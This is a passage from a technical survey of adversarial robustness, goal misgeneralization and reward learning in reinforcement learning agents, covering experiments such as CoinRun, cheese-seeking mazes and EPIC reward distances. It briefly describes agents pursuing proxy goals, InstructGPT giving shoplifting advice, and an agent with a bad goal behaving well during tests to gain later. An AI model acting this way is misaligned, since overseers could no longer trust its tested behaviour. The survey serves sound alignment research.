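Here π_ref is a reference policy and η sets the strength of the adjustment. The term penalises a player for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, and the opponent receives the opposite adjustment. In rock-paper-scissors, ordinary learning can circle the equilibrium forever. The adjustment pulls both players inwards until they settle on a policy between the reference and the true equilibrium. That policy becomes the new reference, and repeating the process moves the players towards the true equilibrium.

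Tseng and colleagues think that PSRO or DeepNash might discover strategies like the cyclic attack during training and remove the weakness, but neither has been tested this way in Go. They point out that Stratego's game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, so the size of Go's game tree alone should not rule out DeepNash. But as with KataGo, DeepNash's good results against ordinary opponents do not show how exploitable it is.

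### Training against distorted observations

Defenders have an easier task when the attacker can only distort an agent's observations by a small amount. The set B(s) of permitted distortions is then known in advance, so training can cover all of them at least approximately. A common method, regularised training, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + κ · max over x in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | x))

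D measures how much the action probabilities change when the agent sees x instead of the true state s, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. If κ is too large, the policy can keep the penalty low by ignoring its observations, which makes it robust but useless.

The maximum is hard to calculate exactly, so many methods use bounds on the network's outputs instead. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range that contains every output an attacker can cause. The range may be much too wide, though. If two units copy x₁ and a third subtracts one from the other, the third unit's output is always 0, but the simplest version of the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

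A small change at one step may be harmless, while several in a row make a robot fall. Andam and colleagues therefore estimate the effect on a whole run. For each action the agent took, they use the output bounds to approximate its probability under the worst permitted distortion, π_wc. They then weight the run by the product

(π_wc(a₀ | s₀) / π(a₀ | s₀)) × (π_wc(a₁ | s₁) / π(a₁ | s₁)) × …

For example, if the distortions make each of ten good actions 0.8 times as likely, the run gets a weight of 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11. The weighted returns estimate how well the agent would do under attack, without new runs or a trained adversary. Long products can become extremely small or large, so the method uses short stretches of each run and increases the attacker's budget gradually.

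This method had the best worst-case return on all three robots tested, but it often did worse than other methods when there was no attack. On Walker2d, it averaged 4,627 without an attack and 2,155 under the strongest one, compared with 6,129 and 401 for the ordinary penalty method. Which is better depends on how likely an attack is and how bad a fall would be.

### Is the loss in ordinary performance necessary?

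Li and colleagues argue that in many tasks, one policy can be optimal both with and without an attacker if the permitted distortions are too small to change which action is best. But when they trained robots directly against the strongest adversary, the average return without an attack fell by 32% to 72%.

They blame the way training searches for policies. The strongest adversary drastically lowers the return of any fragile policy. If the path from a poor robust policy to a good one passes through fragile policies, an algorithm that only takes small uphill steps will stop at the poor one. Even in a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

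Their remedy, BARPO, combines ordinary training with training against a weaker adversary. This adversary picks the distortion that most changes the agent's action probabilities rather than the one that does the most long-term harm. The table gives the average return without an attack, then the return under the worst of six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
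| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO recovers almost all of the ordinary performance and exceeds it on Hopper and Walker2d. This is good evidence that much of the loss came from the training method. But the robots are still far from safe, since the worst attack cuts the Hopper robot's return by 64%.

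Comparisons between defences are less reliable. Li et al. and Andam et al. both tested two older methods, WocaR and RADIAL, on HalfCheetah with the same attack budget. WocaR's worst-case return was 2,270 in Li et al.'s experiments and −89 in Andam et al.'s, while RADIAL's was 1,327 and 4,028. Andam et al. used a very large number of attackers, which might explain WocaR's lower score but not RADIAL's higher one. They also rewrote the code and tested each method without the extra penalties that earlier work had added. Any of these differences could change which defence looks best.

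### Filters and certificates

Some defences clean up the agent's observations without changing its policy. The benchmark by Mohan and colleagues includes a filter that averages the last three observations. For one lunar-landing agent under a strong attack, this raised the return from 59% to 75% of its normal level. But the same filter cut the return of a driving agent, which the attacks had hardly affected, from about 100% to 54%. The attacks also calculate their distortions from the policy alone. An attacker who knew about the filter could take it into account, so the lunar-landing result may be too optimistic.

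Certified training aims for a proof that covers every permitted distortion of the agent's inputs, so no new attack within the same limits can break the guarantee. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues pass the whole set of distorted inputs through the network at once and penalise the size of the output set. They could formally verify the resulting agents for distortions up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning.

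Such a proof is stronger than any number of failed attacks, but it covers only the distortions in its set. A goalkeeper that falls over and wriggles on the ground changes what the kicker sees by much more than a sensor error would. A proof that the kicker is robust to its opponent would have to cover everything the goalkeeper might do during the game.

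## Testing whether the agent learned the intended goal

A policy can withstand every attack in its threat model and still pursue the wrong goal. A tester therefore has to put the agent in situations where the intended goal and a likely proxy goal require different behaviour, and observe which goal it pursues.

### Lost skill or the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that fails in both ways. It moves through a simulated landscape and earns a reward for visiting coloured spheres in an order that changes from run to run. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still got past every obstacle, but it followed the partner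 and collected one penalty after another. It kept following even though its observations included each penalty, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

Both failures lead to a low reward, so you can't tell them apart by reward alone. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) proposes a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent was steering towards some goal or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal behind it. The test calculates the probability of the path under each explanation, averaged over many possible goals and rules. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and its path is more likely under the goal explanation.

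Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a small grid in which any open square could be the goal. One policy went straight to where the goal had been in training, and the test gave it a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. Another had memorised a single route and failed when it started elsewhere, and the test gave it 6.7%. A policy that always found the goal also scored 99.99%, which is why the definition needs the condition about low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define how low the reward must be. The calculation also becomes intractable in large environments, so experimenters mostly use simpler checks.

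Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be able to pursue the intended goal in the new situation. They count it as able if it would pursue that goal after a little retraining. Without this condition, an agent that could no longer recognise coins might seem to have the wrong goal when it lacks a skill instead.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different levels but always put the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

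At least two proxy goals fit this behaviour, "move right" and "reach the wall at the end". To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a final wall that the agent could walk through. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which is evidence for "move right".

The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and guides the policy's learning. In the levels with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. In ordinary levels, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The policy and the critic had therefore learned two different proxies instead of the coin.

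In another experiment, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese that was always in the top right corner of its training mazes. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

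In the last experiment, agents in mazes earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest took one key to open. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy like this one when it is easier to learn than the intended goal. Here, picking up keys gave the agent more frequent signs of progress than opening chests did.

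### How much variety prevents it

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the number of agents that ran past it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level, and the agents learned to find it anywhere. The maze task required more variation. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in an increasingly large region around the corner, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

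Varying the coin's position is easy once someone suspects that it matters, but many other things stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that was trained before the pandemic to arrange a woman's social life and learned the goal of booking restaurants. When she later asks for a video call, it tries to persuade her to go out.

Two of their experiments show how such a change can arise without anyone altering the environment. In one, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can collect shields for protection. Agents trained in runs of 25 steps almost always had monsters nearby, so collecting shields made sense. When these agents ran for 200 steps, they destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they should have been picking apples. Agents trained in runs of 100 steps had experienced the period after the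 monsters were gone and behaved correctly.

In the other experiment, an agent earned a reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. As it became more skilled, it left the forest nearly bare, a situation it had never encountered, and then cut down most of the remaining trees. It learned to chop sustainably only after a long period with almost no reward. In a version where a bare forest could not regrow, it had no chance to learn this.

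The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned to always ask a question first.

A more practical case is harder to classify. InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned the proxy "be informative" from harmless questions. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct. They also say they designed many of their examples to produce goal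 misgeneralization, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### Collecting the coin by accident

An agent that always runs right will often reach the coin by accident, because the coin may lie in its path. A tested agent's success rate therefore means little until the tester knows how often an agent that ignores the coin would reach it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A script that moved or jumped to the right, without using any information about the level, got it in 55.5%. The 3.6-point difference could easily come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain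 view behind the agent.

The script is an imperfect baseline because it lacks the agent's other skills. Shah and colleagues used a better one by testing the trained agent itself on levels where the coin was invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible-coin baseline, but their agents missed the coin less often than expected from this baseline. Those agents may therefore have been weakly attracted to the coin, even after training only on levels with the coin at the end.

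One remedy also looks more effective when compared with the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE, a proprietary algorithm that explores the new levels without any reward and proposes two candidate goals. After a person picked the right one, the agent trained on it and got the coin in 71.7% of levels, a seemingly modest gain over the standard agent's 59.1%. But ACE beat the script's 55.5% by 16.2 points, while the standard agent beat it by 3.6. Outsiders can't easily check how ACE achieves this because the algorithm is secret.

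### Mazes that tell the goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalized these examples by classifying levels by whether they can reveal a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the best route to the corner is also the best route to the cheese. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the maximum. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are C-distinguishing for some C.

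Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Suppose that 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, while in deployment it is always elsewhere. To keep the numbers simple, ignore discounting and give a return of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. A mouse that goes straight to the corner and never meets the cheese on the way has these average returns:

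training: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

deployment: 0

A perfect mouse would earn 1 in both. Real training stops short of perfect, so a designer who accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average would accept the corner-seeking mouse.

The first theorem in the paper generalises this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a policy passes training if its average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that passes training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem shows that this policy exists, but whether training finds it depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

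The second theorem covers an agent trained to keep its regret low, where regret is its shortfall from the best possible return in the same level. An adversary picks the distribution of levels Λ on which the agent's average regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that solves

min over π of max over Λ of Regret(π; Λ)

In the example, the corner-seeking mouse looks nearly perfect on the training mazes, with an average regret of only 0.01. If the adversary chooses only mazes where the cheese is outside the corner, the mouse's regret rises to 1, the maximum.

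Any policy within ε of the minimax solution must come within ε of the best true return in deployment, however rare distinguishing levels were in training. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy plays every level optimally, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every distribution the adversary could choose, including the deployment distribution. With ε = 0.01, the mouse must earn at least 0.99 in deployment.

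The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything, because the bound must then include regret that no policy could avoid. It also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst levels, which mattered a great deal in practice.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Training methods that let an adversary choose the levels are called unsupervised environment design. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two of them with ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix. One method, robust prioritised level replay, draws levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and saves the 4,096 with the highest estimates for repeated practice. The other, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the saved levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

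Both methods have to estimate the best possible return in a level. A simple estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there. The researchers also tried an "oracle", which computes the exact value by solving each maze with a graph algorithm.

The experiments used three small maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

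With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized in the corner and keys games unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough. Policies that failed still did well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills. The 10% threshold is much less reassuring than the 2% that worked in CoinRun, and a designer can't assume a figure from one game will hold in another.

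The adversaries mostly behaved as the theory predicts, picking out the rare distinguishing levels and making the agent practise on them far more often. In the corner game, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, and some learned it with fewer. ACCEL with the oracle did well in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

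With the simple estimate, though, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. The distinguishing levels there have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely earns a high return in them by chance. If the agent has never played a level well, its best return there is low, so the estimated regret is small. The adversary then passes over the levels it should choose. ACCEL's extra freedom to edit levels probably made this worse, by letting the adversary move further toward levels that its bad estimates favored.

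The methods also failed when they had too few distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could copy a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL filled its collection with distinguishing levels even when the training mix had none. The researchers also tested agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was, and some agents that found it in almost every position missed it in a few.

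Regret-based methods take about twice as much computing time as ordinary training, so ordinary training might catch up if it ran for longer. In the dish game, longer training did eventually fix the problem when 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing. When distinguishing levels were rarer, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

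The dish game was partly set up to favour the proxy, because the agent's observation included six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, all the methods were fairly robust. The thresholds may therefore be poor estimates for real systems, where nobody knows how prominent the proxies are.

The results also supported Dennis and colleagues' warning about adversaries that minimise the agent's return. In the corner game, the mouse could not reach the cheese in usually about 80% of the mazes such an adversary collected, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn mazes with the cheese in the corner. Agents trained against this adversary learned so little that they failed even on ordinary mazes.

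A big advantage of the regret-based approach is that nobody has to guess the proxy goal in advance. But it rests on two assumptions. First, the designers must be able to generate situations where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. For example, if the simulator always puts the cheese in the corner, it can't show that a mouse has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. Second, the reward must be correct in those situations. If it is wrong, which is likely in rare cases that nobody thought about, the adversary will make the agent practise the wrong behaviour.

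### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Neither theorem predicts which goal an agent will learn when several fit its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this from the training history. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on another coloured shape. Afterwards, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, some with colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

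Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, based on three quarters of the pairs. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, however, the agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so colour influenced it more than shape. The two experiments used different images and training set-ups, and their conflicting results are a good reason not to expect a simple rule about which features agents prefer.

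Goals from the earlier stage of training also persisted. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and training raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and the values of both features rise equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the object starts with a value of 2 because it is a cross. The remaining 2 is split evenly, so black ends up at 1 and cross at 3. Red stays at 2, so the old goal persists. Black would have reached 2 if the agent had trained only on the black cross, so the earlier training also reduced how much the agent learned to value black.

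In the full model, features can be learned at different speeds, and learning about one can affect another. The model uses the same 57 parameters for all agents. When fitted to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages well. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young tested only agents in mazes, with one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one training run per training history. It is still unknown whether a similar approach would work for a language model after many stages of training.

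### Does the agent really have a goal?

A network that makes a character run right may have a habit rather than a goal. Shah and colleagues use the word "goal" only to describe behaviour. On their definition, an agent has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there amounts to performing a task well, even if the agent has no desires and its network doesn't represent the goal. The CoinRun results support this caution, since the policy's behaviour didn't match the values assigned by the critic that trained it.

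Even as a description, "goal" is useful if it predicts what the agent will do next, as Brown and Young's scores did. But the same behaviour can fit several goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why watching behaviour may not show which goal an agent has. An agent that keeps failing may lack the skill rather than the intended goal, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well during a test because this helps it later.

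In one study, GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigated grids written out as text. When a grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% without the key.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. This can help separate the explanations, because a move that looks senseless on the real grid may make sense on a mistaken map, in which case the error is in the model's representation of the grid. But probes show only that the activations contain this information,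 and further experiments are needed to show that the model uses it.

Some policies are simple enough to read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. The agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that one layout rather than to look for the goal.

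*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. Its example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a set of measurements. The developers want it to report honestly what it believes, including about things they can't observe, such as whether the sun was shining. If the developers' judgements are always correct in training, an agent that says whatever they would judge to be true gives the same answers there as an honest agent. The two agents answer differently only when the developers are mistaken. The result also applies to minimax-regret training, because the developers can't give the right reward in the situations that would distinguish the two agents.

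## Learning the reward from people and testing it

Tests for goal misgeneralization take the reward function to be correct, but a correct one can be hard to write. Most people can tell whether a table is clean, but it is hard to define "clean" in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Designers therefore often learn the reward from people, usually by asking them to compare examples of behaviour or by watching them do the task. Either method only estimates the reward, so the result needs testing before an agent relies on it.

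### Learning from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent. The contractors picked the better clip, called the pair a tie, or said the two could not be compared, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Each answer typically took three to five seconds. A reward model learned to score each of the agent's steps so that the scores explained the contractors' answers. Meanwhile, the agent trained to maximise those scores and supplied new clips.

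The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices. If r₁ and r₂ are the total scores of the two clips, then

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second, so a surprising answer changes the scores more.

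People sometimes choose the wrong clip even when the better one is obvious. If one clip scored 20 points more than the other, the formula would give the wrong answer a probability of about one in 500 million, and a single mistake would produce a loss of 20. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Every answer then has a probability of at least 5%, so the loss on a single answer never exceeds 3.

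With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also worked where no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

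A reward learned from comparisons can reflect only what people notice. The robot tasks' original rewards penalised large forces in the joints, and the researchers removed this penalty because people can't see force in a video. The formula also treats people's mistakes as random. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, warns that systematic bias in the answers could lead to poor estimates of what people prefer.

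### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what a person does. Its main attraction is the amount of data available, since people act all the time and rarely compare clips. But people make mistakes, so the algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's actions relate to what they want.

One common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to

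exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. In another model, the person never makes a mistake. In a third, maximal causal entropy, the person trades off a high return against varied actions.

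People's mistakes have patterns that these models leave out. For instance, people tend to overvalue immediate rewards and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Someone who wants healthy teeth may keep putting off a dental appointment because they are bad at planning, but an algorithm that assumes all mistakes are random will infer that they don't care much about their teeth.

An algorithm that learns the behavioural model and the reward together by looking for the simplest joint explanation will always have degenerate solutions available. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in 2018, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). One degenerate solution is that the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do.

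### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even unlimited data and a correct behavioural model can't determine a unique reward. The simplest reason is that doubling every reward doubles every return, so the best policy stays the same.

A less obvious reason is potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s), the potential, for each state and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

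Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential along the three-step route through the maze is 5 at the start, 2 and 7 on the next two squares, and 0 at the exit. The three steps then earn −3.2, 4.3 and −6 instead of 0, 0 and 1, and the return falls from 0.81 to −4.19. The drop is exactly 5, the potential of the start, because the potentials of the later squares cancel out. Every other route from the start also loses 5, so the agent has no reason to change its route.

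Reward can also be shifted between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two squares with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each square gives the same expected reward as 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the person follows the Boltzmann model with a known β, shaping and this kind of redistribution are the only ambiguities left. The learned reward then ranks every policy correctly in the environment where the algorithm observed the person. The same holds for the maximal causal entropy model. A perfect demonstrator usually reveals less, because the data show which policies are best but not how the others rank. Mistakes are informative in the Boltzmann model because people make worse ones less often.

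The remaining ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. If the action in the example now led only to the second square, one reward would give 1 for it and the other would give 0. According to Skalse and Abate, after any change in the transition distribution, however small, two rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can rank policies in opposite orders.

### When the behavioural model is wrong

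Some errors in the behavioural model are harmless. If a person picks the better of two actions 95% of the time, an algorithm that assumes β = 3 infers a difference in value of about 1, while one that assumes β = 1 infers about 3. The wrong β only rescales the reward. If the designer needs only the best policy, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who might take any action but is most likely to take the best one, whereas a model that assumes a perfect demonstrator leaves no room for mistakes.

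A slightly wrong discount factor is much more dangerous. Suppose a person discounts with γ = 0.9 but the algorithm assumes 0.91. The algorithm then can't distinguish a reward from the same reward with shaping calculated at 0.91. Suppose also that this shaping uses a potential of 1,000 for one square of the maze and 0 for every other square. If an agent uses the shaped reward with γ = 0.9, the shaping no longer cancels, and the agent in effect gains 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, each time it enters that square. The reward for reaching the exit is only 1, so the agent ignores the exit. A larger potential would make the error larger. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models are not robust to such errors, or to small errors in the assumed transition distribution.

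These theorems show that reward inference can fail in the worst case, but not that it usually does. An algorithm need not choose a potential of 1,000, and one that favours small or simple rewards might avoid it. A similar theorem about slight changes in the observed behaviour relies on rewards that are almost zero everywhere, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them.

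*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay that sets out the programme behind these theorems, argues that if slight errors in the behavioural model can cause large errors in the reward, "we should probably give up on IRL". Skalse and Abate draw a milder conclusion. They recommend using the method cautiously, checking the rewards it learns, and combining demonstrations with other data.

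### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Researchers usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching the result. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) points out that this test can mislead. A policy may behave badly because training failed, even if the reward is correct, and it may behave well even if the reward is wrong. For example, suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

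They instead compare the learned reward directly with a reference reward, using a measure called the EPIC distance (for equivalent-policy invariant comparison). The first step removes any potential shaping from both rewards by replacing each R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where A is a random action, S and S′ are independent random states, and E is the average over them. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for entering s′, but it also subtracts Φ(s′) from the reward for every step out of s′. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ therefore cancels the first effect. Subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels the −Φ(s), and the last term removes the constant that remains.

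The second step takes a sample of transitions and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward makes no difference. The last step converts ρ into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5. Unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0 and a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

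Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the regret from optimising the wrong reward. The regret is at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the reference reward and K grows if the sample neglects transitions that the optimal policies make. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,600 · K · ‖R‖ · D, so D must be tiny for the guarantee to be useful. The bound does hold under any transition distribution, as long as the sample covers what the policies do there.

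They tested the distance in a simulated maze where a ball has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models on data generated from the true reward and measured each model's distance from the true reward, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

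| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inverse RL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inverse RL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
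| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances clearly separate the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, even for the maze with the moved wall. The inverse reinforcement learning algorithm also trains a policy alongside each reward. Those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, so anyone who judged the rewards by these scores would have approved both.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to pass the test despite being wrong. It matches the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The random policy rarely goes there and the expert almost never does, so only the mixture reveals the error.

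### Later distances and their limits

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which Gleave co-wrote, criticizes EPIC's guarantee because the bound grows with the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same return. The paper proposes a family of distances that also ignore the redistribution of reward between an action's possible outcomes. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

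Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The standard STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, a 2022 variant of EPIC that accounts for the environment's dynamics. But STARC did worse on a simulated robot arm, where it put the distance between two equivalent rewards at about 0.9 when it should have been 0. Skalse and colleagues think the calculation turned noise into apparent distance. STARC still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

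STARC has a stronger guarantee than EPIC, but only for an environment whose dynamics are known or observable. EPIC doesn't depend on the dynamics, so a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be deployed in may still prefer it. No distance that ignores the dynamics can predict regret in every environment, because even opposite rewards cause no regret where actions have no effect.

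EPIC also needs rewards for many transitions that may never occur. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, found that with such limited data, EPIC was hardly better than comparing the raw rewards. Their replacement, SRRD, is less affected by missing transitions. When used to identify which agent an inferred reward came from, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons.

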